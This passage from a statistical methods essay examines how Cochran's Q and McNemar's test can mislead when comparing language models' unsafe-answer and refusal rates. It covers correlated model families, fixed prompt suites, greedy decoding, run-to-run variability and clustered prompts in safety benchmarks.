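where the Z's are independent standard normal variables. Each Z² has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The weights are never negative and add up to k − 1. They depend on the covariances between the models, which measure how far their unsafe answers tend to fall on the same prompts. To find the weights, subtract each row's mean from its results, take the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of what remains, and rescale them to add up to k − 1. If there are fewer than k − 1 of these, the other weights are zero.

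If every weight is 1, the sum has the usual chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. If the weights differ, Q still has mean k − 1, but its variance is 2 × Σw², which is larger than the usual 2 × (k − 1). As a result, the test usually rejects a true null of equal averages more often than it should.

The variance of a 0/1 result depends only on its rate, so models with equal average rates have equal variances. The weights are then all 1 exactly when every pair of models has the same correlation. This condition is easy to check, because two models with a common rate r and a correlation ρ disagree on a share of prompts equal to

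2 × r × (1 − r) × (1 − ρ).

Every pair must therefore disagree on about the same number of prompts. Researchers already have these numbers if they have run McNemar's test on each pair.

Descriptions of the test often leave out this condition. *One citation, one vote!* (2025), which analyses surveys where consumers tick the words that describe a product, says that Q follows the chi-square distribution in large samples if the products have equal proportions. The correlations must also be equal for this to hold.

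Small differences in how often each pair of models disagrees have little effect on the test. In the invented population above, A and B disagree on 32.7% of prompts, and C disagrees with each of them on 43.3%. The weights are 0.82 and 1.18, and a nominal 5% test rejects about 5.1% of the time. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, the three pairs disagreed on 26, 26 and 28 prompts, so the ordinary p-value was also reasonable.

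### Copies, fine-tunes and model families

The error is much larger when some models are nearly identical. Take again two copies, A and B, and a different model C. Let b be the number of prompts on which A and B are unsafe and C is safe, and c the number on which only C is unsafe. Leaving out the prompts on which all three agree, the column totals are b, b and c, and the formula for Q reduces to

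Q = 2 × (b − c)² / (b + c).

This is twice McNemar's statistic for A and C. The copy adds no information, but the test counts it as another model. If b is 10 and c is 20, McNemar's statistic is 3.33 and Q is 6.67, with approximate p-values of 0.068 and 0.036. In large samples, Q exceeds its threshold of 5.99 whenever McNemar's statistic exceeds 3.00, which happens 8.3% of the time if the average rates are equal.

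This case occurs in real data. With one majority label per prompt, Weidener and colleagues found no disagreements between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the Q of 46 for the three versions is twice the McNemar statistic of 23 between version 4.7 and either earlier one. The published Q of 212.43 is also nearly twice McNemar's statistic, which is 109.0 without a continuity correction. Version 4.7 has so many extra refusals that this doubling doesn't affect the conclusion, but it could change a borderline result.

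Larger panels can produce false positives more often. With ten models in two families of five identical models, Q is nine times McNemar's statistic for one model from each family, because the table's ten columns contain only one real comparison. The 5% threshold for ten models is 16.92, which Q exceeds whenever McNemar's statistic exceeds 1.88, or about 17% of the time if the families don't differ. For k models in any two families of copies, Q is k − 1 times McNemar's statistic, however the models are divided between the families.

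| Models in two families of copies | Q as a multiple of McNemar's statistic | False-alarm rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 17.0% |
| 20 | 19 | 20.8% |

Few researchers would compare exact copies, but many compare fine-tunes, which developers make by training a base model further, usually on far less data. Fine-tunes of the same base share most of what they learned, so they may fail on many of the same prompts. The next table shows what happens when three models have the same average rate, but A and B disagree with each other less often than either disagrees with C.

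| Disagreements between A and B, relative to those with C | False-alarm rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| The same number | 5.0% |
| Half as many | 5.6% |
| A quarter as many | 6.7% |
| A tenth as many | 7.6% |
| None | 8.3% |

The two earlier Opus versions disagreed with each other about a twentieth as often as they disagreed with version 4.7, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 8%. With ten models, five from each of two families, the rate would be about 13% if models in the same family disagreed a quarter as often as models in different families.

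Some of the evidence on how similar related models are is indirect, because it measures how often models choose the same wrong answer, while Q depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guesses. For two related Llama models, the figure was 97%. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more.

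Company names don't reliably show which models are similar. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. It is safer to count how often each pair of models disagrees on the suite.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models on safety prompts and found that rates of refusal and unsafe compliance varied less within model families than between them. Models with similar rates may still fail on different prompts. The correlations that Chang and colleagues found are more relevant, at 0.984 for models with shared initial training and 0.779 for models with different training data. If single answers had these correlations, models with different data would disagree about 14 times as often as models with shared training. Randomness in single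 answers would reduce that ratio.

A simulation can miss this problem if it makes every pair of models equally similar. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends one overall test before any pairwise comparisons, either an analysis of variance or the Friedman test, which is the same as Q for 0/1 data. In a simulation of four models with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the analysis of variance gave false alarms 5.2% of the time. The paper's real data came from three Mistral models, two Yi models and one Qwen model, whose correlations are much less likely to be equal.

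### What statisticians found in the 1970s

Even the data in Cochran's 1950 paper, reproduced in the statistical software guide *Marginal Homogeneity Tests*, included two identical columns. The data record whether diphtheria bacteria grew from 69 specimens on four media, and media B and D gave the same result for every specimen. With all four media, Q is 8.05 and the p-value is 0.045. If B and D count as one medium, Q falls to 4.33 and the p-value rises to 0.11. Neither p-value is precise, because only six specimens had results that differed between media.

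Berger and Gold (1973) showed in *Note on Cochran's Q-Test for the Comparison of Correlated Proportions* that the test's error rate can exceed its nominal level even in very large samples. To rule this out, the null hypothesis must also require equal correlations between the treatments.

Later in the decade, statisticians worked out Q's distribution without that requirement and proposed a correction. It multiplies Q by

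e = (k − 1) / Σw²

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with e × (k − 1) degrees of freedom. This matches both the mean and the variance of the weighted sum. With two copies and one different model, the weights are 2 and 0, so e is 1/2 and the correction gives exactly McNemar's test. In simulations, this approximation was closer to Q's true large-sample distribution than the ordinary chi-square curve.

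Berger and Gold also considered using Q to test a stricter hypothesis, proposed by the statistician Albert Madansky, that the treatments are interchangeable. They found that Q can miss some departures from it however large the sample. In the invented population of role-play, encoded and plain prompts, for example, C behaves differently from A and B on two thirds of the prompts, but Q would be significant only about 5.1% of the time with either 2,000 or 200,000 prompts. Q can therefore miss a failure of the same-probability null, and it can also reject too often when the equal-average null is true.

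### Estimating the correlations from the data

A more general solution is to estimate all the variances and covariances. The researcher picks one model as a reference and, for each prompt, subtracts its 0/1 result from those of the other k − 1 models. Let d be the list of average differences and S the covariance matrix of the differences across n prompts. The test statistic is

W = n × dᵀ × S⁻¹ × d,

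where dᵀ is d written as a row and S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. If the average rates are equal and there are many randomly drawn prompts, W approximately follows the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whether or not the correlations are equal. The choice of reference model does not affect W.

In the example with 200 prompts, W is 8.5, with a p-value of 0.014. That p-value is close to the 0.020 from Q because the three pairs disagreed about equally often.

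W needs more data than Q because the researcher must estimate S. Bugni and colleagues used a statistic of this kind to compare three periods at five cut-off points, which required ten differences. When the periods were interchangeable, the test gave false alarms 35.8% of the time with 30 units, 9.9% with 120 and 5.8% with 480. The problem should be smaller in a yes/no comparison of three models, which needs only two differences, but a comparison of ten models needs nine. The estimate of S would also be imprecise if few prompts were informative, even in a long suite.

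Shuffling can correct much of this error if the researcher recalculates S, and then W, after each shuffle. Bugni and colleagues proved that this method is valid at any sample size when the columns are interchangeable, and approximately correct in large samples when they are not. In their simulations with three periods, its false-alarm rate stayed between 4.6% and 5.3% in both cases, even with 30 units.

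If two models never disagree, S has no inverse and W is undefined. The researcher can then keep one of the two and report that they gave identical results.

Some types of regression also allow for unequal correlations. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used generalised estimating equations (GEE) alongside Q, grouping all the answers to versions of the same original prompt. With robust standard errors, GEE estimates the uncertainty from how results vary together within each group, so it does not need every pair of results to be equally correlated.

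A statistical model that gives each prompt one difficulty score, shared by all language models, is less flexible. It treats equally capable language models as interchangeable, so it cannot represent a family that shares particular weaknesses. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) fitted such a model alongside Q, but used it only to describe the items' difficulty and relied on paired tests for its comparisons.

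Readers who have only a published Q can check it cautiously by dividing it by k − 1 and comparing the result with 3.84, the 5% threshold for one degree of freedom. In large samples, this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for any pattern of correlations. Mandujano Reyes reports a Friedman statistic of 22.2 for six models. Dividing by 5 gives 4.44 and a p-value of 0.035, compared with the published 0.0005. The difference is still significant, but the evidence could be much weaker than the published p-value suggests. A result that fails this check may still be real, and readers can examine it more precisely with W or pairwise tests.

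All these corrections rely on independent random draws of prompts, because they use the sample to estimate how often the models fail together in the population. But random sampling alone does not make Q a correct test of equal average rates, because it does not make every pair of models equally correlated.

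## What the test can show when the prompts are fixed

Most safety suites are fixed lists of prompts, not random samples. A p-value requires some element of chance, which can come from the models instead of the choice of prompts. Models usually generate their answers partly at random, so a second run on the same prompts would give a somewhat different table. This variation is enough to make Q a valid test of some claims about those exact prompts.

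### The origin of the random-blocks assumption

The usual assumptions appear in W. J. Conover's textbook *Practical Nonparametric Statistics*, and later reference works repeat them. *2008春季 無母數統計講義* (張, 2008), lecture notes based on the book's third edition, gives two assumptions for Cochran's test, that the researcher selected the blocks at random from all possible blocks and that the results can be coded 0 or 1 in the same way for every treatment. In the worked example, three basketball fans each predict the results of twelve games selected at random.

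The derivation in the notes doesn't assume that the blocks were selected at random. 張 supposes that all k treatments have the same probability of success, p, within a block, but that p can differ between blocks. The variance of a single result is then p(1 − p). If a block has Ri successes, the obvious estimate of this variance is (Ri/k) × (1 − Ri/k). This is too low on average, and multiplying it by k/(k − 1) corrects it exactly. Each block therefore provides an estimate of its own variance, and the sum of these estimates how much the column totals should vary by chance. The blocks can be of any kind, as long as there are enough of them for the column totals to be approximately normal.

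Random selection matters for a different hypothesis, the equal-average null. 張 describes the null hypothesis this way for two treatments, as equal proportions in the population. Twelve games can support a claim about all games only if they are representative of the rest.

NAG's manual page for *g08alf (test_cochranq)*, which cites Conover and reuses the basketball example, contains the same mixture. It includes the random-blocks assumption, but its null hypothesis, that every treatment has the same probability of a 1 within each block, is about the blocks in the table.

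Cochran's 1950 formula has no term for a population of blocks either, but that doesn't show what he wanted to conclude. His data came from bacterial specimens, and a bacteriologist would presumably want the result to hold for future specimens too. Tate and Brown's complaint about secondary sources mainly concerned rows on which all treatments agree, so it is not evidence against the random-blocks assumption.

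### Where chance can come from

In many experiments, chance comes from randomly assigning treatments. Cox (1966), in *A simple example of a comparison involving quantal data*, analysed a study of whether rocking keeps newborn babies from crying. On each of 18 days, the experimenters took the babies in a hospital nursery who were not crying, chose one at random to rock, and left the others alone. After a set period, 3 of the 18 rocked babies were crying, compared with 48 of the 125 others.

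If rocking had no effect on any baby, each baby would have cried or stayed quiet whether or not it was rocked, and only the random choice would have decided whose result counted as "rocked". On average, about 6.5 of the 18 chosen babies would then have been crying, and the probability of three or fewer crying was 4.5%. Cox noted that this argument does not need hard-to-check assumptions about the chance of crying on a particular day or whether babies cry independently. It also works whether or not the 18 days were a random sample.

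Kartsonaki and Cox describe the same argument for matched pairs. A random choice decides which member of each pair gets which treatment, so m pairs have 2^m equally likely assignments. McNemar's test follows without a model of how the outcomes arise. They call this argument powerful but limited, because it does not lead naturally to an estimate of the effect's size.

A comparison of language models has no such random assignment. At any given moment, an experimenter has to choose whether to rock a baby or leave it alone, but every model can answer every prompt, and model A's answers always go in model A's column.

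Some experiments give every treatment to every unit. *Cochran's Test*, from Washington University in St. Louis, has a worked example that compares four ways of soothing 12 newborns, with a result for each baby under each method. An experimenter could randomise the order of the methods, since a baby may be calmer or more tired by the fourth method. A model that starts each prompt in a new conversation has no memory of earlier ones, so randomising the order would not provide a useful source of chance.

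| Source of chance | What would change in a repeat | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Which unit gets which treatment | The treatment affected these units |
| Random choice of prompts | The prompts | Population claim |
| Random output | The answers to the same prompts | Fixed-suite claim |

Only the last two are available when every model answers every prompt. If the prompts are fixed as well, only random output remains.

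### When the models have equal probabilities on every prompt

Suppose the same-probability null is true, so that on any given prompt all k models have the same chance p of an unsafe answer. If the models answer independently, a particular arrangement of R ones and k − R zeros in that prompt's row has probability

p^R × (1 − p)^(k − R).

Suppose every model independently refuses a given prompt with the same probability p. The probability of that prompt's row of results then depends on how many refusals it contains, but not on which models refused. Given the row total, every arrangement is equally likely, whatever the value of p. A test that shuffles results within rows is therefore exact for any fixed list of prompts, even one that is unrepresentative, unusually hard or full of near-duplicates. The prompts don't have to be a random sample. The only restriction is that the researcher must not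 have used the answers in the table to choose them.

A significant result then means that the models' refusal probabilities differ on at least one prompt in the suite. It doesn't show which prompt or support any conclusion about prompts outside the suite.

If the prompts are fixed and each answer is independent, repeated answers to one prompt are also valid rows for testing whether the versions have the same probability of refusing each prompt. Weidener and colleagues' table for three versions of Claude Opus has about five rows per prompt. Under these assumptions, its Q of 212.43 is evidence that the versions' refusal probabilities differ on at least one prompt in the suite. The same table overstates the evidence for a claim about a wider population of prompts.

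Researchers can easily overlook dependence between models' answers. Software often lets users set a random seed, the number that starts the random generator. Suppose a provider offers one model under two names, and a researcher runs both with the same seed alongside a third model. The first two columns could be identical even though the answers are random. A nominal 5% test would then give a false alarm about 8.3% of the time, the same rate as for copies on randomly drawn prompts.

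A change that affects many rows at once also invalidates the calculation. If a provider's content filter fails for an hour while one model is answering, that model's unsafe answers will cluster in the prompts it received then. The test could correctly detect a difference between the models as they ran that day, but the difference would be weak evidence of how they normally behave.

### When only the averages are equal

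Suppose instead that the models have equal average probabilities over the fixed suite but differ on single prompts. Q compares the observed spread of the column totals with the spread that shuffling predicts from the row totals. If the answers are independent, the observed spread is on average

(1 − 1/k) × Σ pij(1 − pij),

where pij is model j's probability of an unsafe answer to prompt i and the sum covers all prompts and models. This is the correct value for the denominator of Q. Let mi be the average of the k models' probabilities on prompt i. The spread that shuffling predicts is on average

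(1 − 1/k) × Σ pij(1 − pij) + Σ (pij − mi)².

The extra term, Σ (pij − mi)², is zero only if the models have equal probabilities on every prompt. Otherwise the denominator is too large and Q tends to be too small.

Two models can disagree on a prompt because they have the same probability of refusing and happen to give different answers, or because they reliably behave differently on that prompt. Shuffling their answers treats both kinds of disagreement as chance. On a fixed suite, however, the reliable differences do not vary from run to run, and under the null hypothesis that the models have equal average refusal probabilities, they cancel in the totals.

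Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts. On 50 prompts, model A has a 0.9 probability of an unsafe answer and model B has 0.1. On the other 50, the probabilities are reversed. Each model gives 50 unsafe answers on average. Each answer has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the difference between the two totals has a variance of 200 × 0.09 = 18.

McNemar's test uses the number of disagreements as its estimate of this variance. The models disagree on a prompt with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the test uses about 82. This exceeds the actual variance by about 64, which is the sum over the prompts of the squared difference between the two probabilities, 100 × 0.8².

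McNemar's test gives a significant result at the 5% level only if the two models' totals of unsafe answers differ by about 18 or more. The true standard deviation of this difference is only 4.2, so if the models don't really differ, a significant result occurs a few times in 100,000 runs instead of 5 times in 100. The test is also weak at detecting real differences, since a gap of nine unsafe answers would be significant with the correct variance.

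The figure of 82 would be right if the researcher had drawn the 100 prompts at random from a population in which the two kinds were equally common. The split between prompts on which A does badly and prompts on which B does would then vary from draw to draw, adding exactly 64 to the variance. This extra term therefore belongs in the calculation only if the claim is about the population rather than the fixed suite.

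The effect is milder in the invented population of role-play, encoded and plain prompts. When the researcher draws prompts at random, Q gives a false alarm about 5.1% of the time. If the suite is a fixed list with equal numbers of each kind, the average Q falls from 2 to about 1.64 and the false-alarm rate falls to about 2.6%.

If two models have the same average refusal rate on a large fixed suite, McNemar's test finds a significant difference at a rate no higher than its significance level. A significant result therefore supports a difference in average rates on that suite, but a real difference may go undetected because the variance is inflated.

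With three or more models, Q is still too small on average, but in some cases it can reject too often. Suppose models B and C always give the same answers, unsafe on half the prompts and safe on the other half. Model A gives the same answers too, except that it has a 1% chance of giving the opposite answer on each prompt. All three models average 50% unsafe answers. The extra term is tiny because the probabilities differ by only 0.01, and Q is twice McNemar's statistic for A and B. In a large suite, the false-alarm rate is about 8%. As with random prompts, this happens because two columns contain the same information.

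Confidence intervals have a similar problem. Kartsonaki and Cox derive the variance of the difference in rates for m pairs as

(D − d²)/m,

where D is the probability of a disagreement and d is the difference between the two treatments' probabilities. This is the basis of the simple interval given earlier for two models. They assume that d is the same for every pair. If it varies, the correct formula for fixed pairs subtracts the average of the squared differences, which is larger than the square of the average difference. The usual interval is then too wide for a fixed-suite claim. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it extends about 18 percentage points either side of the estimate, when 8 would be enough.

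One answer per prompt is usually not enough to separate the two kinds of disagreement. A model that gives an unsafe answer could have had a probability of 1 or 0.3 of doing so. In extreme cases, though, the number of disagreements is informative. Two independent models with equal probabilities disagree on a prompt at most half the time, so 82 disagreements on 100 prompts would be very strong evidence against the same-probability null. McNemar's test doesn't use this evidence because it depends only on how the disagreements split between the two models.

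### When nothing varies

Under ideal greedy decoding every probability is 0 or 1, so each pij(1 − pij) is zero. The correct variance for a fixed-suite claim is also zero, and the denominator of Q consists entirely of the extra term.

In the earlier example with 200 prompts, model A gave 30 unsafe answers and model C gave 44. If both used greedy decoding, another run would produce 30 and 44 again. Model C has the higher unsafe-output rate on this suite, and it would even if the gap were a single prompt. This conclusion doesn't require a significance test, although the judge may have misclassified some answers.

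A researcher can still calculate the exact p-value of 0.009. A and C disagreed on 26 prompts, and 0.9% of the 2^26 ways to swap or keep their results on those prompts give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6. But nobody swapped the results at random, so this percentage is not the probability of anything that could have happened in the study. It could serve as a rough measure of how lopsided the split is, though the counts already show that 20 to 6 is more lopsided than 3 to 2. Calling it a p-value also suggests a random process that did not take place.

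The p-value has its usual meaning if the prompts are a random sample from a wider population, because another sample would have produced different disagreements between the models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used greedy decoding, but its harmful prompts were a random sample, so its tests on them can support conclusions about the collection they came from. Unless the researchers also drew the benign prompts at random from a larger set, the p-values for the benign tables depend on treating those prompts as a random sample.

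Greedy decoding also removes chance, but its results can differ from a model's average behaviour under ordinary sampling. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) compared one greedy answer with 50 sampled answers for each question in four benchmarks of reasoning and instruction-following. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on the reasoning benchmark MuSR with greedy decoding and 29.0% with sampling. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, it scored 74.5% with greedy decoding and 71.1% with sampling. These were not safety tests, but an unsafe-output rate could differ in the same way. An exact result from greedy decoding may therefore be wrong for a product that samples its answers.

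### How often refusals change between runs

The output of real systems can vary even with greedy decoding. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding.

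An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which a model's 20 answers did not all get the same label.

| Model | Flip rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 92.5% |

These flips include changes from refusal to partial compliance, not only switches between refusing and complying. The rates also include the effect of changing the temperature, so they are higher than repeated runs at one setting would give. They also depend on which model labels the answers. When Llama 3.1 70B did this instead, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 32%.

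Larsen reports a flip rate of 9.5% at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model doesn't sample tokens at random, so the variation may come from tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors, which can change the next token when two are almost equally probable.

The true share of prompts whose label changes at temperature zero may be higher than 9.5%. On average, 95.1% of the answers to a prompt at that temperature had the most common label. If only 9.5% of prompts had any change, nearly all of those prompts would have to split about as evenly as five answers and three labels allow. More likely, the 9.5% leaves out prompts where only one answer had a different label. In either case, a researcher who wants to treat the results as fixed should check by rerunning at least part of the suite.

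The least stable prompts mostly asked for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books, while prompts with obviously harmful words tended to be more stable. A suite of plain requests for weapons instructions might therefore have fewer flips. The models were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found the most stable results in the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B, though on other kinds of task.

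The label of a single randomly chosen answer matched the majority label of the 20 answers 92.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.0% with the majority of three answers and to 97.8% with the majority of ten. If the labels were simply safe or unsafe, a single-answer agreement of 92.4% would mean that two runs of the same model disagreed on roughly 70 to 120 of the 876 prompts. Those disagreements could make the two runs look like different models, but each run should have the unsafe answer in about half of them. McNemar's test handles this case correctly on a fixed suite, because both runs have the same probability of an unsafe answer on every prompt.

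### Reducing repeated answers to one cell

Repeated answers make it possible to separate random output from differences between prompts. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the variance of one model's average score. Let n be the number of prompts, r the number of answers to each, μ the model's average probability, and σ² the variance of its probabilities across prompts. Then

variance = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(n × r) + σ²/n.

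The first part comes from random output and shrinks as r grows. The second comes from the choice of prompts, so collecting more answers to the same prompts does not reduce it. Only the first part matters for a claim about a fixed suite of prompts.

For Llama 3.1 8B on MuSR, with 50 answers to each of 756 questions, Zhang and colleagues report a standard error of 1.00 percentage point, which reflects both the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's output. Their formula implies that random output alone contributes about 0.19 points. With one answer per question, the total would be about 1.65 points and the contribution from random output about 1.3. Fifty answers per question therefore determine the score on these questions very precisely, but they improve the estimate for a wider population of questions much less.

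Q needs one 0 or 1 in each cell, so a researcher with ten answers per prompt must reduce them to one label. The rule for doing this changes the question. If each answer has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe answer in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

Different rules can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of giving an unsafe answer on each prompt, while model B always gives an unsafe answer on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest.

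| Rule for marking a cell unsafe | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer is unsafe | 10% | 10% |
| Any of ten answers is unsafe | 65% | 10% |
| At least six of ten answers are unsafe | About 0.01% | 10% |

Model A looks much worse than B if one unsafe answer in ten counts as a failure, and much better if most of the answers must be unsafe. Both results are valid. The "any" rule suits a threat in which an attacker can keep asking until the model complies. The majority rule describes what a model usually does, so it misses rare failures.

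If two models have equal probabilities on every prompt, those probabilities remain equal when the researcher applies the same rule to the same number of answers from each model. Shuffling therefore remains exact for the same-probability null. But applying a rule to several answers can make equal averages unequal. Models A and B have equal averages when each cell contains one answer, but very different averages under either of the other rules.

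The number of answers per prompt must also be the same for every model. If each answer has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the "any" rule marks 41% of cells unsafe with five answers and 65% with ten, so two such runs of the same model would appear to differ by 24 points. This can happen by accident if some answers fail to arrive and the researcher applies the rule to the rest.

As the number of answers to each prompt grows, the majority label becomes almost fixed, since it depends only on whether the probability of an unsafe answer is above or below one half. A model that gives unsafe answers 45% of the time on every prompt would then get the same column of zeros as one that does so 5% of the time. No prompt would be informative, so the formula for Q would give zero divided by zero and the test could not detect the difference between the models.

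## How curated prompt sets depart from random sampling

Researchers who use Cochran's Q to draw conclusions about a population of prompts need a sample that represents it. In a simple random sample, every prompt has the same chance of selection, and choosing one does not make any other more likely to be chosen. Nobody has a complete list of the harmful requests that people might send to an AI model, so researchers build their prompt sets in other ways. They write several versions of one request, keep prompts that made earlier models fail, and set quotas for types of harm. Once they publish the set, developers can train on it. Each of these practices affects Q differently.

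### How researchers built some well-known suites

For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 combine the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of them then worked from this summary to write 510 harmful behaviours by hand. A behaviour is something a model should not do, such as writing an email that spreads a false claim about an election. The set has 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that come with background text and 110 that come with an image.

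Researchers use an attack method to turn each behaviour into one or more prompts. Some methods adjust the wording to the model under attack, so two models may face different prompts for the same behaviour. The block in a Q test is then the behaviour, and the test compares models under attacks tailored to each. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench as a standardised benchmark that is especially useful for developing attacks and defences together.

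*XSTest* (2023) introduced a suite of 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history, to find models that refuse too much. The suite soon became too easy, and *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama 3 70B could properly answer nearly all of the prompts. If every model answers nearly every prompt, few informative prompts remain for Q.

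Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench* to correct an imbalance in older suites. They sorted the prompts of ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and found over three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. *SORRY-Bench* has ten prompts in each category, 440 in total. They reused earlier prompts, often with changes, and wrote new ones for categories that had too few. They phrased all 440 as instructions, then added 20 reworded versions of each (8,800 more prompts), including questions, slang, misspellings, translations and ciphers.

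Cui and colleagues used language models at almost every step of building OR-Bench, which also tests for excessive refusal. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote about 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories. It then rewrote each request into five prompts that should sound harmful but be safe. Three other models voted on whether each prompt was safe. About 80,000 prompts passed, and the researchers published them along with a harder subset of about 1,000.

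*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer suite from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks. The suite's prompts are meant to draw out bad answers in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps one set of prompts hidden and offers another for practice. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on AILuminate to fix problems the designers had found in an earlier version.

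Older suites also supply prompts for new studies. Li and colleagues took 132 of their 200 prompts from SORRY-Bench and the other 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept only prompts that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled unsafe, which ruled out 87 of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts. They chose ten prompts in each of 14 categories, added 60 from the real conversations and allowed no category more than 25. They also dropped the longer of any two prompts that shared more than 80% of their combined vocabulary.

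Li and colleagues used similar rules to assemble a second set of 262 prompts, 138 of which were also in the first set. They compared how often 13 models' refusals had features such as apologies or moral criticism, and the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.977. This is good evidence that another selection from the same two sources would show the same styles of refusal. The comparison covered only answers in which the models refused, so it provides little evidence of how often they refuse.

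### Prompts whose results move together

Suppose a researcher duplicates every prompt and its results in the invented example with 200 prompts. The table now has 400 rows. Q doubles from 7.8 to 15.6 and the p-value falls from 0.02 to about 0.0004, although the researcher has learned nothing new.

Exact copies are easy to find and remove. Prompt clusters, groups of prompts whose results tend to be correlated, cause a milder form of the same problem. They are often variants of one template or translations of one request.

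For a comparison between models, it matters most whether the differences between the models are correlated across prompts. If a group of prompts is equally hard for all the models, many of its rows contain only ones and have no effect on Q. A group distorts the comparison more if it affects one model in particular. For example, if a certain role-play story works only on model A, every prompt that uses the story tends to add to A's total and to no other.

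Suppose each cluster has m prompts. Let ρ be the correlation, within a cluster, between the difference that two models show on one prompt and the difference they show on another. If each difference has variance v, the sum over the cluster includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρv. Its variance is therefore

m × v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Independent prompts would give m × v. The ratio of the two,

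design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

measures how much the clusters increase the variance. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. For exact copies, m is 2 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 2 and 400 prompts are worth 200.

The formula for Q treats the rows as independent, so clusters increase the observed spread of the column totals but not the expected spread. If the clusters are equal in size and every pair of models is equally correlated, Q is too large by a factor of the design effect. The next table shows the result for three models with equal average rates and a large suite.

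| Clusters | Design effect | False-alarm rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5% |
| Pairs, ρ = 0.2 | 1.2 | 8% |
| Groups of five, ρ = 0.2 | 1.8 | 19% |
| Exact copies | 2.0 | 22% |
| Groups of 21, ρ = 0.1 | 3.0 | 37% |

SORRY-Bench prompts form clusters of 21 if a researcher uses every prompt together with its 20 rewordings. Xie and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change how often models comply, so the versions are far from exact copies. But with clusters this large, even a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster would reduce the 9,240 prompts to an effective sample size of 3,080. The five rewrites of each request in OR-Bench also form clusters.

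Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how clusters of questions affected Anthropic models' scores on three public tests of ability. The naive standard error treats all questions as independent, while the clustered standard error allows for related results within a group. The design effect compares variances, so it is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the naive one.

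| Test | What forms a cluster | Clustered error divided by naive error | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | One mathematics question in ten languages | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 1.10 | 1.2 |

DROP and RACE-H both group questions by passage, but DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three. The correlation within passages also seems to be higher in DROP. A researcher therefore cannot take the correction for this grouping from another test with a similar design.

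Miller's ratios describe the score of a single model. In a comparison, difficulty that the models share cancels out, so the correction may be smaller. For two models, Miller gives a clustered standard error computed from the difference between their scores on each question.

Safety suites often don't label which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) looked for groups with an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. They measured clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight groups. The three text categories of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Four prompt sets from Garak, a toolkit for testing the security of language models, scored between 0.73 and 0.88.

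Llewellyn and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which prompts in the same group share one success rate and the number of groups is unknown. They applied it to two small language models on the four Garak sets. Treating every prompt as an independent sample overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same factors applied to differences between models, the Q of 7.8 in the invented example would shrink to between 6.0 (p = 0.05) and 1.4 (p = 0.50).

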